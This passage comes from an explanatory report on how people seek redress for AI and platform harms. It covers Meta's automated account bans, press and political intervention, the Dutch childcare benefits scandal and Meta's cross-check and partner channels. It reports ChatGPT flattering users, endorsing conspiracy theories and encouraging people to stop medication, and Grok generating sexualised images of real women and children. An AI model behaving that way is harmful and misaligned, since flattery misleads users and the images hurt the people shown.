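The problem continued after the publicity. In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram and said it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years (Meta, 2026). By July, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking the company to explain its bans and let a human review appeals, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting.

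One of the people in that report, Camille Hanson, ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for deletion in March, citing its rules on fraud. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the FTC and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn. None of this worked until the New York Times intervened.

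Meta's spokesman replied that its new moderation tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. He added that Meta's older tools had made all five bans the newspaper asked about. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) says that people in the US and Canada were over 30% more likely than before to recover a hacked account.

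Both figures are relative, so they don't show how many people the company still fails. Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images relating to children. As an illustration, if human staff had made mistakes in 1% of those cases, they would have wrongly accused 6,350 people. Tools that made 13% fewer mistakes would still have wrongly accused about 5,500, or 11 times the number who wrote to the BBC.

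In June 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, published its first case on the permanent closure of an account. The decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), upheld Meta's closure of an account over threats of violence. It also describes more than 750 public comments, largely from people who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought Meta was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation content. Others said they could not appeal, or that they had paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises contact with support staff, and still got no useful help.

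People who write to Meta's Oversight Board to get an account back are in a similar position to those who write to Ofcom, because the Board's rules do not let it treat their complaints as appeals. The Board recommended that Meta let users explain in writing why a ban is wrong and have people review the difficult cases. Meta welcomed the decision and promised to review the recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

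SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) relays Canadian news reports about Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman whose 20-year-old Facebook profile Meta closed in September. She pressed the appeal button, and within minutes Meta told her the case was closed and she could not appeal again. After that, only chatbots answered her. When The Canadian Press asked about the case, Meta pointed the agency to its blog post about account support.

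In *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, Ströbele Romero (2026) interviewed Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin. When Soza Martínez followed Meta's link to appeal, he saw a notice that the company was reviewing his documents, though he had not yet sent any. PRAZZLE Arts, an arts platform in Hamburg, paid for Meta Verified but reached a person only once, and that person could not help. Meta permanently closed the platform's account a few months after suspending it. Ströbele Romero asked Meta whether a human always checks an appeal, a question to which the Digital Services Act is directly relevant, but Meta did not answer.

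A prominent account fared much better that month. On 17 October, during nationwide protests against President Trump, Meta took down the Instagram account of the organisers, No Kings. Legum's *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (2026) reports that the account was back after about 90 minutes, though the group could not post again until after 5 p.m. Meta apologised the same day. It said a tool linked to Anthropic's Claude had set off an automated defence by reading posts about four times as fast as a person would (The News International, *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account*, 2026).

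Ninety minutes is much shorter than the two months Ryan first waited. This may be partly because unusual browsing speed is easier to check than an accusation of child exploitation. But the protest was national news and Meta was facing accusations of censorship, so the company also had a strong reason to look at once.

### The letters that led nowhere

These stories make the press look like a good way to get an account back. That impression depends on which stories journalists tell. The chance that writing to a newsroom works is:

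chance that a journalist takes up the case × chance that the company acts when asked

The BBC reported that Meta frequently overturned bans when the BBC raised individual cases, but it did not say how many it raised. If it asked about 20 of the 500 people who wrote in and Meta restored 15 accounts, Meta would have acted on 75% of the cases the BBC raised but helped only 3% of the people who wrote in. Readers mostly hear about the 15, and few people outside a newsroom know how many others wrote in without getting help.

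Some of those 15 would have got their accounts back anyway. Edmonstone's account came back after 12 days, and the BBC does not credit its own enquiry. Platforms in the EU reverse about 30% of the decisions that users appeal, without a journalist's involvement. Measuring the effect of press attention would require comparing people whose cases a journalist raised with similar people who had no such help, and no newsroom seems to have published that comparison.

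Still, Meta probably does restore accounts because journalists ask, and the timing in some cases is good evidence of this. Meta restored Lucia's account about seven hours after the BBC's enquiry, when she had been without it for just over two weeks. If the account had been equally likely to come back at any moment in, say, 15 days, the chance of it coming back in those seven hours would be about 2%. Such a coincidence is more likely if a journalist picks the most striking example from many, but it would be odd for it to happen repeatedly.

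Being a journalist or appearing in the news does not always get an account restored. CTV News describes John Kosich, a television reporter in Cleveland, Ohio, who was covering the bans when Meta closed his own account. He paid for Meta Verified and got the account back, but lost it again a few days later. After two weeks, Meta told him that it could do nothing more, and the 16-year-old account stayed closed. The same report describes Felicia Chalikias, a Canadian who ran a spray-tanning business and estimated that she had lost half of her clients.

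Journalists also choose whom to help. The BBC's article featured a cancer patient and a future lawyer, and a Los Angeles television report in the AI Incident Database featured a children's intensive-care nurse, who told the station, "I reached out to Channel 7 because I was desperate." An audience will readily believe all three. A man with an old criminal record could be just as innocent but would be a much riskier subject for a story.

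Newsrooms could measure their own effect on how companies handle complaints with little extra work. A newsroom with 40 plausible cases and time for 20 could choose 20 at random, raise them with the company, and compare the outcomes of the two groups a month later. The people left out would be no worse off than if an editor had passed over them.

### Chatbots that recommend a journalist

More people are writing to newsrooms, partly because chatbots suggest it. In *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems* (2026), Jason Koebler describes the emails that reach 404 Media, a small technology news site known for investigating large platforms. A man in Russia had lost an Instagram account with 13 years of photographs. He asked ChatGPT how to get it back, and then whether he could email Meta. ChatGPT told him he probably couldn't, suggested contacting journalists,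 gave him Koebler's address and wrote the email in English.

404 Media received dozens of such messages over a few months. When staff asked people how they had found the site, everyone who answered said a chatbot had recommended it. Some tips deserved attention, but others did not, such as one asking 404 Media and seven other news organisations to investigate poor iPhone reception. An Italian painter with account problems sent a dossier of nine screenshots. One man's email about his unreliable ChatGPT assistant came from the assistant itself, with three attachments.

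Emailing a reporter about harm from an AI system is free and might work, so it is reasonable for each person to try. But as more people do, each tip is less likely to get attention. If a reporter can look into five tips a week, one in four gets attention when 20 arrive, and one in 40 when 200 do. Newsrooms have no rules for handling these tips and no duty to answer them. Unlike the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), they also cannot require companies to reply.

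Polished writing also becomes a less reliable sign of how serious a case is, as may have happened at companies that handle complaints. A busy reporter will look for other signs, such as a large following or an introduction from someone the reporter knows. The people who most need an outside route would then find it hardest to use. Koebler's account covers only one site, 404 Media, which may get more of these emails than other newsrooms because chatbots name it so often.

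### When publicity changes the system

The best argument for publicity is that it can expose faults that no complaint queue would reveal, and get them fixed for everyone.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how people posted examples on social media of ChatGPT endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. Some had come across the problem in their ordinary work, and others had set out to provoke it. Enough people posted about it that OpenAI noticed and withdrew the update about a week after releasing it.

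Someone who reads in the press or on social media that ChatGPT has praised a stranger's bad idea can try a similar question and post the result, so one odd answer soon becomes a pattern that others have confirmed. People who fill in a private form can't easily do this because they never see each other's reports. Private feedback may even have done harm in this case, since OpenAI said afterwards that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the flattery worse.

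The second episode began in late December 2025, when users of X started asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the woman's own picture, and some of the images showed children. After an international outcry, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened an investigation. X first restricted image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. In mid-January 2026 it announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Journalists who tested Grok afterwards could still get some sexualised images.

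A takedown form would have been a poor way to raise this problem, because it has no place to report that the company's own tool is making more of the pictures. Even if X had granted every request, Grok would have gone on producing new images. Governments were threatening X with fines and bans at the same time, so publicity alone may not have brought about the change. The change did not itself remove the images people had already made and saved, so the women pictured still needed a takedown process that worked.

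Both faults were easy to show to strangers. Anyone could understand a screenshot of ChatGPT praising an absurd plan, and Grok's images were already public. Dai and colleagues point out, about the ChatGPT episode, that social media exposes only the kinds of problem that can spread there. When a hiring program slightly lowers one group's chance of an interview, nobody has a screenshot to post. A false accusation of child abuse doesn't spread in the same way either, because most people who receive one would rather hide it.

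A company that grouped similar reports and watched for sudden increases could have seen the flattery or the undressed photographs in its own records, if its forms let users report the system as well as a single post. As of June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public reporting system for AI in mainstream use that did this. Until companies build such systems, publicity will remain one of the few ways to find this kind of fault, and it will miss many others.

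Meta's bans were visible too, and a year of coverage led to restored accounts and apologies, but the mistakes continued. This may be partly because the problem is harder to fix. OpenAI could go back to the previous version of its model and X could switch off a feature, and few users had a good reason to object. If Meta makes its software slower to ban people for child exploitation, it will wrongly accuse fewer parents but also leave more abusers on the platform. The press covers both kinds of failure, so a story about a wrongly banned father pushes the company to be more careful, while a story about an abuser it failed to ban pushes it to close accounts like Declan's more quickly.

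## Asking a politician to step in

A politician can put pressure on a company without any news coverage by having a staff member call it. The best-documented example involving AI is that of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old high school student in Aledo, Texas. In October 2023, a classmate copied photographs from her Instagram account and used an AI app to make her appear nude. He did the same to eight of her friends and sent the images from several Snapchat accounts. Within a day they had spread through the whole school.

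At a Senate hearing in Dallas in June 2024, transcribed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Take It Down* (2025), her mother, Anna McAdams, described what happened next. She could find nobody at Snapchat to talk to, so she filled in the form, explained the situation and heard nothing. The sheriff's department served a warrant and warned her not to expect an answer to that either. (A warrant usually demands records that identify an account's owner, so its failure was separate from that of her takedown requests.) In *Testimony of Mrs. Anna McAdams* (2024), she put the whole wait at eight and a half months.

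She had also begun contacting state representatives and the office of Ted Cruz, a US senator for Texas, in December 2023, according to The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes*. Cruz's office replied in April and later flew her to Washington to discuss a bill on deepfakes. When they met in June, Cruz asked whether the images were still up. She said they were, and he told his staff to call Snapchat that afternoon and, if necessary, put him on the phone with its chief executive. He told the hearing that the images came down within an hour. At an earlier press conference, recorded on Dailymotion, he had said it took 24 hours, and McAdams also remembered hearing the news after 24 hours.

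The escalation was slow too. McAdams waited four months for a reply, and about two more passed before Cruz asked that question. His office seems to have wanted her mainly as a witness for a bill, and the removal was almost a by-product.

Snap, which owns Snapchat, has answered mostly in general terms. In CBS News' *Teen victim of AI-generated "deepfake pornography" urges Congress*, a spokesperson said that Snap had efficient ways to report such images, acted quickly on reports and was "disheartened" to hear from families who felt ignored. Snap's *Enhancing the Safety of our Community* (2025) adds that its safety teams work around the clock, special categories let them deal with intimate images first, and staff typically answer emergency police requests within 30 minutes.

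Both versions could be true. Snapchat users report a message or an account from inside a conversation. A mother who never received the images may have had nothing to report that way, and her form may have gone to a different team. This is a guess, and it does not explain the warrant. But Snapchat removed the accounts within a day of the call, so it could evidently find them.

### What the phone call adds

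A call from a senator's office reaches a person, because large technology companies employ staff to deal with legislators. Those staff can go straight to the colleagues who remove content. The call is also an implicit threat. Cruz was the senior Republican on the committee that oversees internet companies. Snap's chief executive had testified to another Senate committee on 31 January 2024, during the family's wait, and then had to answer senators' written questions about child safety (Spiegel, 2024). If Snap had ignored Cruz, its chief executive might have had to explain why on television.

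Government agencies have written rules for handling requests from members of Congress. Judge-Lord, Grimmer and Powell (2022), in *The Effects of Shifting Priorities and Capacity on Policy Work*, note that officials often tag letters from Congress "VIP" and that agency rules often require a faster reply and a more senior signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Considerations in Member Involvement in Executive Agency Actions* (2025) mentions statutes and ethics guidance that can restrict what members do for constituents. Researchers can request an agency's log of letters from Congress under freedom-of-information law, but neither Congress nor a company such as Snap has to release a record of a phone call between them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often offices make such calls, for whom, or how often they fail, and politicians tend to publicise the successful ones.

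Politicians can also use this kind of call to suppress lawful speech, which Cruz has campaigned against. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on October 29th* (2025) accuses the Biden administration of pressing platforms to delete posts about the pandemic and elections, although Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, notes that the Supreme Court had largely rejected such claims. The Berry images were an easy case because they showed children and broke Snapchat's own rules. A call about a disputed political post would be much harder to defend, and it would be just as hidden from the public.

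Other people at the Dallas hearing had no senator to call for them. Hollie Toups, an adult whose real intimate photographs had appeared online more than ten years earlier, got them off one site only after she went to a private investigator. A campaigner described a woman whose former partner had put her photographs on a fake Facebook profile. Facebook received 400 requests to remove them and refused because it believed the fake profile was the real one. McAdams said that parents should "not have to know someone in order to protect our children".

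A single call from a politician delays other people's reports very little. It can do more harm by settling the one case that might have embarrassed the company into fixing its reporting form.

### Whom politicians help

Judge-Lord and colleagues built the largest record of this kind of help. They sent 429 freedom-of-information requests to US federal agencies and obtained 487,890 contacts from members of Congress, nearly all from 2007 to 2018. They classified a sample of 371,255 by purpose. Of these, 65% were on behalf of individual constituents, 9% were for non-profit bodies and local governments, and 7% were for individual companies. Most of the rest concerned policy. By number of requests, ordinary people are therefore the main beneficiaries.

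But the data for those 12 years include only about 39,000 contacts a year, or one for every 8,000 Americans, and the chance of getting one depends partly on who represents you. Senators averaged 156 contacts a year, but Robert Byrd of West Virginia averaged 510. Michele Bachmann, a member of the House of Representatives, made six in her first year. Some of this variation reflects how many people ask for help, but similar districts also get quite different levels of service. Members who became committee chairs made 24% more contacts and helped constituents no less than before, while newly elected members did less. So a constituent of a powerful veteran has an advantage unrelated to the seriousness of her case.

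The logs record whom members helped, but not whom they turned away. *Legislator Advocacy on Behalf of Constituents and Corporate Donors* (Powell, Judge-Lord and Grimmer, 2021), by the same three researchers, examines whether donations affect whom legislators help. It analyses 6,230 letters that legislators sent from 2000 to 2018 to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines and regulates electricity markets. Nearly 45% were on behalf of companies, and about 35% were on behalf of individuals, most of whom objected to an energy project. A legislator who had received $200,000 from the energy sector was twice as likely to write in support of an energy company as one who had received nothing, but no more likely to write for constituents. This correlation doesn't establish that donations caused the support, because energy companies may give money to politicians who already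 agree with them.

In an experiment reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2022), a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had donated to campaigns. The organisation told some offices, chosen at random, that the guests were donors, and described them to the others only as constituents. Senior officials came to the meetings more than three times as often when they knew about the donations. A meeting doesn't guarantee help, but someone who can meet a senior official has a much better chance of getting a call made on their behalf.

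A sender's apparent race can also affect whether a politician answers. In October 2008, Butler and Broockman (2011, *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?*) emailed 4,859 state legislators to ask for help registering to vote. Each legislator received one email, randomly signed with either a name that strongly suggests a white sender, Jake Mueller, or one that strongly suggests a Black sender, DeShawn Jackson. When the email mentioned no party, 60.5% of legislators answered Jake and 55.3% answered DeShawn. White Democrats and white Republicans favoured Jake by similar margins, 6.8 and 7.6 percentage points, while minority Democrats favoured DeShawn by 16.5 points. When the email mentioned a party's primary election, the overall gap disappeared, though Republicans still answered DeShawn less often.

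Costa (2017), in *How Responsive are Political Elites?*, combined 41 experiments on whether officials answer messages, 33 of them in the US. Officials answered 53% of messages on average. Senders from racial or ethnic minorities were about nine percentage points less likely to get a reply, or five in an alternative model. Elected officials answered less often than unelected ones. Results varied across experiments. Rivera-Burgos and Rubio, in *Responsiveness to Coethnics and Cominorities*, found no average gap between Black and white senders, but Latino senders got fewer replies.

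Political self-interest also affects whom politicians answer. For *Black Politicians Are More Intrinsically Motivated to Advance Blacks' Interests*, Broockman wrote to 6,928 state legislators under a name that suggested the sender was Black, asking for help with unemployment benefits. Legislators who were not Black were much less likely to answer if the sender lived outside their district and so could not vote for them. Black legislators usually answered anyway.

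These experiments measured replies to simple questions that an assistant can answer in a few minutes. Persuading a company to reopen a case takes more effort, and the gaps could be larger or smaller for that kind of request. The experiments show that writing to a politician is a poor substitute for a fair formal process, since almost half of all messages get no reply. Costa left out a Swedish experiment, where the response rate was close to 100%, because the law there requires officials to answer every request and to treat requests equally.

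### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Cruz's staff solved one family's problem with a call. In the Netherlands, after years of unsuccessful formal objections, politicians helped expose a failure that had harmed tens of thousands of families.

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare in advance. From 2013 the benefits office that made these payments, then part of the tax authority, used a risk-classification model that learned from past applications to predict which new ones contained errors or fraud. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the country's data protection authority ruled discriminatory in 2020. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the reviewers received no explanation of why the model had given an application a high score.

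The model was only part of the problem. In some of the worst cases, investigators stopped payments to all the parents who used a particular childcare agency, without needing a score from it. The office also applied an all-or-nothing rule. For example, a mother who had received €9,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share would have to repay the full amount. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and the office refused payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence.

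Parents could object, but their objections went to the office that had accused them. In 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the office had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families and had kept them waiting far too long. It had stopped their payments in 2014 because of suspicions about one agency in Eindhoven. Parents who went to court usually did no better. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted that the law required full repayment.

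Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the Eindhoven agency, represented many of these parents. Because she had many of their files, she could see that the cases were alike, which a parent with one baffling letter could not. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, questioned the government and demanded documents. From 2018 the reporters Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL published what they and the parents had found. Inside the tax authority, a legal adviser named Sandra Palmen had warned in March 2017 that the office had wronged the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them, but her memo did not become public until 2020.

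The responsible junior minister resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary inquiry blamed the tax authority, ministers, the courts and parliament itself, and the government resigned in January 2021. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, of the nearly 70,000 who had come forward. Authorities had also taken some of their children into care. 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), a government letter, describes the measures for these young people.

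Compensation has been slow. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, and can claim more if their losses were greater. The state has assessed almost all applicants, according to a progress report for the first half of 2026, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). The additional claims are causing the delay. Parents can enter their losses on a government website, MijnHerstel, and get an offer in about a month, or tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which works out the damage. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), SGH takes three times as long, yet four in five choose it. It completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675 for the state to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie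 toeslagen* (2026), Moinat, a member of parliament citing *Trouw*, put the wait before SGH starts on a claim at 180 days.

Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the minister in charge. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the state is generally expected to miss the deadline. Palmen said that a year's delay would cost about €200 million and that she did not want one. Members of parliament have suggested sorting the parents into categories or taking the simple cases first. The list of victims may also grow. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, asked the government about a ruling published on 25 November that holds the state liable for harm to one victim's children.

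This case applies only partly to companies. Dutch members of parliament could demand the tax authority's papers from a minister who answered to them, and no platform answers to a parliament in that way. But the parents' objections failed in a more familiar way. Like Declan, the parents were appealing to the organisation that had accused them, and nobody reviewing a single file had reason to notice a pattern.

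### From one case to a right for everyone

Politicians' attention to a few people can be justified if it leads to a right that everyone can use, as it did with the Take It Down Act. Cruz, who introduced the bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in June 2024, told the Tribune that Elliston was "the impetus for this bill". It passed the Senate that December but was attached to a spending package in the House, and Woodward blames Elon Musk for derailing it in *Democrats and Republicans have a common enemy* (2024). Elliston and her mother kept campaigning, with support from Melania Trump. The Senate passed the bill again in February 2025, the House then passed it with two votes against, and President Trump signed it in May. The duty to remove images within 48 hours took effect a year later.

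That was more than two and a half years after Elliston's classmate sent out the pictures, but other people can now make the same demand, including girls whose mothers have never met a senator and adults like Toups, whose images were real and did not involve AI. In the Netherlands, attention that began with a few hundred Eindhoven families led to compensation for more than 40,000 parents.

The objection is that politicians choose cases with sympathetic and visible victims, and that these cases then shape the laws. Toups's experience supports this. She and others had been asking for help for a decade, but Congress created a federal right to removal only after people began using AI to make fake nudes of schoolgirls. The girls were plainly innocent, the harm was easy to explain, and hardly anyone would defend the boys who caused it.

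The people Meta wrongly banned for child exploitation are a useful test of the objection, because they were seriously harmed but few politicians want to be seen taking their side. Tens of thousands complained in 2025, and Congress has given them no right to have a person review the decision, which fits the objection. But someone in Declan's position does have a right to appeal in the EU. That right came from a general reform of platform rules and did not depend on finding a suitable victim. The Dutch parents also fit the objection poorly, since the state had labelled them fraudsters and many came from immigrant families. It took a lawyer, two politicians and two reporters several years to get the public to see them as victims.

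Being a sympathetic witness is not enough either. Norring (2026), in *Testimony*, told a Senate subcommittee about her son Devin, who had died of fentanyl poisoning six years earlier, and about Snapchat's part in his death. This was not mainly an AI harm, but it concerned the same company, and few witnesses are more sympathetic than a bereaved mother. She and other parents have backed the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms responsible for designing their services with children's safety in mind. According to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA*, the bill passed the Senate in 2024 and stalled in the House. Its sponsors reintroduced it and gathered 75 co-sponsors, but it had not advanced by the hearing in May 2026.

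The difference probably comes from what each bill requires of companies. Removing an image when the person in it objects takes little work and is easy to check, and Snap, Meta, Google and TikTok all endorsed the Take It Down Act. A duty to design safely is open-ended, and people disagree about which designs and which content harm children. A few cases cannot prove this explanation, but it suggests that a visible victim gets a law most easily when the remedy is narrow. People wrongly accused by software might do better to ask for something specific, such as a human decision within 14 days, than for fair moderation in general.

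Politicians can also use their access to companies to help people they have never met. In January 2026 a group of senators wrote to social media companies about sexual deepfakes, asking for their internal guidance to moderators, their safeguards on image generators and their methods of stopping people from profiting from the images (Office of Senator Schiff, *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media*, 2026). In a similar letter, politicians could ask how many takedown requests and appeals had gone unanswered for more than a month. McAdams's would have been among them.

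## Help from inside the company

An employee can help with a report of AI harm in two ways. She can move one person's case forward, as a cousin at the platform might for Declan. That gets his account back but does not help the next father whose account is closed. She can also disclose a harm that the company is not dealing with, for example that its software flags thousands of family photographs and managers have shelved the fix. This is usually called whistleblowing, and it might lead to better software without reopening Declan's account.

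### Oops

Meta had an internal system for such favours, called Online Operations, or Oops, which the Wall Street Journal described in November 2022. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly fires employees for account takeovers and accepting bribes* (2022), an employee entered the email address to attach to a locked account and answered questions about the reason. The system then sent the request to Meta's community team for priority handling. According to TechSpot, it was for public figures, celebrities, business partners, and the friends and family of employees. Other users had to use the ordinary forms.

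Staff filed about 22,000 Oops tasks in 2017 and 50,270 in 2020. The company's workforce also more than doubled in those years, so requests per employee hardly changed, and much of the growth probably came from more people having a friend on the staff. The 2020 figure is about 140 tasks a day, too few to have delayed other people's appeals much. As with a senator's phone call, the greater harm may be that the company is under less pressure to fix the form, since an engineer whose mother gets her account back through Oops never finds out what the ordinary appeal is like.

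Platforms struggle to tell a locked-out owner from a thief pretending to be one, and an employee who has known the owner for years can settle the question. But Oops worked by attaching a new email address to an account, so anyone with access, including contractors who worked as security guards at Meta's buildings, could also give an account to a thief. The Journal reported that Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors in about a year for taking over accounts improperly. Some had accepted thousands of dollars in Bitcoin, according to Neowin's *Meta cracks down on rogue employees exploiting "Oops" and taking bribes*. Brooke Millard, a model with 650,000 Instagram followers, paid $7,000 to a company that had an insider restore her account. One former guard said he had only helped about 20 friends and relatives.

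Meta's spokesman replied that nobody should pay for account recovery, which breaks its terms of service, and that the company would keep acting against such schemes. SiliconANGLE blamed Meta's poor customer service for creating the market. That probably explains Millard's case, but some of the buyers were hackers, and a better appeal form would not have deterred them.

### Paying for help

Meta has since begun selling access to its staff through Meta Verified, a subscription that cost $11.99 a month on the web when it launched in 2023. This is fairer than Oops in one respect, because a dressmaker with no friends at Meta can buy it. It also gives security guards no reason to sell accounts.

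There is little evidence on whether a subscription helps, and what exists is discouraging. The subscribers who complained to the press or the Oversight Board, such as the reporter John Kosich, got no lasting help. But satisfied subscribers have little reason to contact either, so these complaints can't show how often a subscription helps. Meta could find out by comparing how quickly and how often it reverses wrongful bans for subscribers and non-subscribers.

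Charging customers to have the company correct its own mistakes is harder to defend than the amount charged, because it gives the company a reason to leave the free appeal as it is. Article 20(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a non-discriminatory manner, but it does not specify whether a faster appeal for subscribers would break that rule.

### The cross-check lists

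Meta has given prominent users of Facebook and Instagram help before they complain. It usually removes an ordinary user's post as soon as it decides that the post breaks its rules. But under a programme called cross-check, a post by someone on a special list stays up until more reviewers have looked at it.

In 2021, the public learned how Facebook's cross-check programme worked because an employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal documents, which the Wall Street Journal reported on. The programme covered millions of accounts and allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have removed, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*. Amnesty International, which condemned the system, noted that the documents also suggested Facebook had "white-listed" some users, so the extra review never took place. Facebook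 replied that it removes content that breaks its standards, whoever posts it.

Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice, explaining in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) that it had built cross-check to avoid removing posts by mistake. Meta told the Board that it attempted about 100 million enforcement actions a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily. There is also a case for checking posts most carefully where a mistake would affect the most readers.

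The Oversight Board concluded in December 2022 that Meta had chosen users for its cross-check lists largely for business reasons. Business partners and government leaders had clear criteria for getting on the lists, but journalists and civil society groups did not. Decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, and even harmful posts remained visible during that time. Meta also gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check made decisions more accurate, which was the program's stated purpose.

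The lists therefore affect both people in this report's examples. A girl who reports a fake nude may wait longer if a listed singer posted it than if a classmate did, although Meta says it removes some extremely severe content before the extra review. If a father is on a list, closing his account generally triggers a cross-check review, according to Meta's reply to the Board. Meta also said in that reply that it could not allow appeals for some kinds of content, such as violations of its child sexual exploitation policy. People in the EU have since gained a legal right to appeal.

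The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta promised to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, declined five and said it would study one. It agreed to clear its backlog, separate business partners from human rights cases where possible, and publish the categories of people on the lists. It refused to let users apply for a place, arguing that abusers would exploit the process, and refused to mark listed accounts publicly, arguing that abusers would target them. It also refused to warn people who report a listed account that the decision may take longer, so the girl would not know why she was waiting.

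Meta kept the lists and, in April 2024, renamed that part of the programme Secondary Sensitive Entity Review. In late 2021, Meta had added another part, which uses software to pick posts for a second look based on their content, regardless of who wrote them. Meta says the vast majority of cross-checked content comes through this part. This is the part that could help Declan, but only listed users get the extra review automatically.

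### Partner organisations

Companies also let some civil society groups report problems without using the public form. Meta's Trusted Partners programme had 465 member organisations in 122 countries in early 2023. Members are unpaid and use a separate channel to report death threats, hacked accounts, incitement and wrongful removals. They depend on Meta's goodwill, whereas platforms must by law prioritise notices from the EU's trusted flaggers.

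Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023) reviewed the programme through interviews and surveys with 24 partners. Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media, is also a partner. It says the programme matters most in places where ordinary users report little and Meta's automated systems cannot handle the local language. Almost all the partners it interviewed had waited more than a month for some answers, and more than a third had waited several months. Internews received one reply 232 days after its report. Partners in Ukraine usually heard back within 24 to 72 hours, while partners in Ethiopia, where a war in the Tigray region had killed hundreds of thousands of people, regularly waited weeks or months for replies to similar reports.

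Apart from the Ukrainians, the partners with the best experiences bypassed this privileged channel and messaged someone they knew at Meta on WhatsApp or Signal. One partner's results improved dramatically when Meta replaced its contact for the country with someone who understood local politics. Another partner, after hearing of layoffs, considered writing to Mark Zuckerberg to ask him not to fire its contact.

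One partner reported posts falsely accusing a man of belonging to ISIS, and Meta found no violation. The posts came down only after someone killed the man and the partner sent Meta a news article about the murder.

Internews chose partners for its review from its own contacts because Meta does not publish its list of partners and declined to tell them about the review. Meta objected that the small sample did not give an accurate picture. It said it expected to deal with most reports in one to five days but refused to give average response times.

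Meta later published some figures, after the Oversight Board criticised it for taking eight days to remove a video from Haiti that a partner had reported. The video showed a crowd trying to reach a prisoner. According to Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel*, partners reported over 11,800 pieces of content in the second quarter of 2022 and over 49,200 in the same quarter of 2024. The share of cases that Meta resolved within five days rose from 69% to 81%, and the median time fell from 1.02 days to 0.87.

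These figures are compatible with the partners' complaints. If Ukrainian partners sent 80 of every 100 reports and got an answer in a day, while Ethiopian partners sent the other 20 and waited two months, the median would be one day and Meta would resolve 80% within five days. Meta also gives figures by region, but its regions are whole continents, which would hide differences between countries within them. Because volume has grown so much, the number of slow cases has probably risen. If cases grew in line with pieces of content, about 3,700 pieces took longer than five days in the 2022 quarter and about 9,300 in the 2024 quarter. Two of the partners Internews interviewed had stopped reporting, which would also improve the average.

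Meta (2026) reports that the programme led to the removal of more than 60,000 pieces of content in 2025, but its account gives no response times. Knowing where to write is not always enough. What To Fix's *EU* (2026) describes a campaign group that contacted Meta's executives and press team, used the reporting buttons and sent formal legal notices between June 2025 and July 2026. The group wanted Meta to stop accounts linked to sanctioned pro-Russian organisations from earning money on its platforms, but found that some still appeared able to do so.

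### What a worker may disclose

A worker who finds a harm that the company is ignoring needs someone to report it to and some protection against losing her job. The table lists the main routes for staff at AI companies.

| Route | Status | Who can use it or is protected | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reporting | EU law requires a channel at companies with 50 or more workers; California requires an anonymous one at the largest AI developers | Mainly the company's own workers | Breaches of EU law in the areas covered; in California, the same matters as SB 53 |
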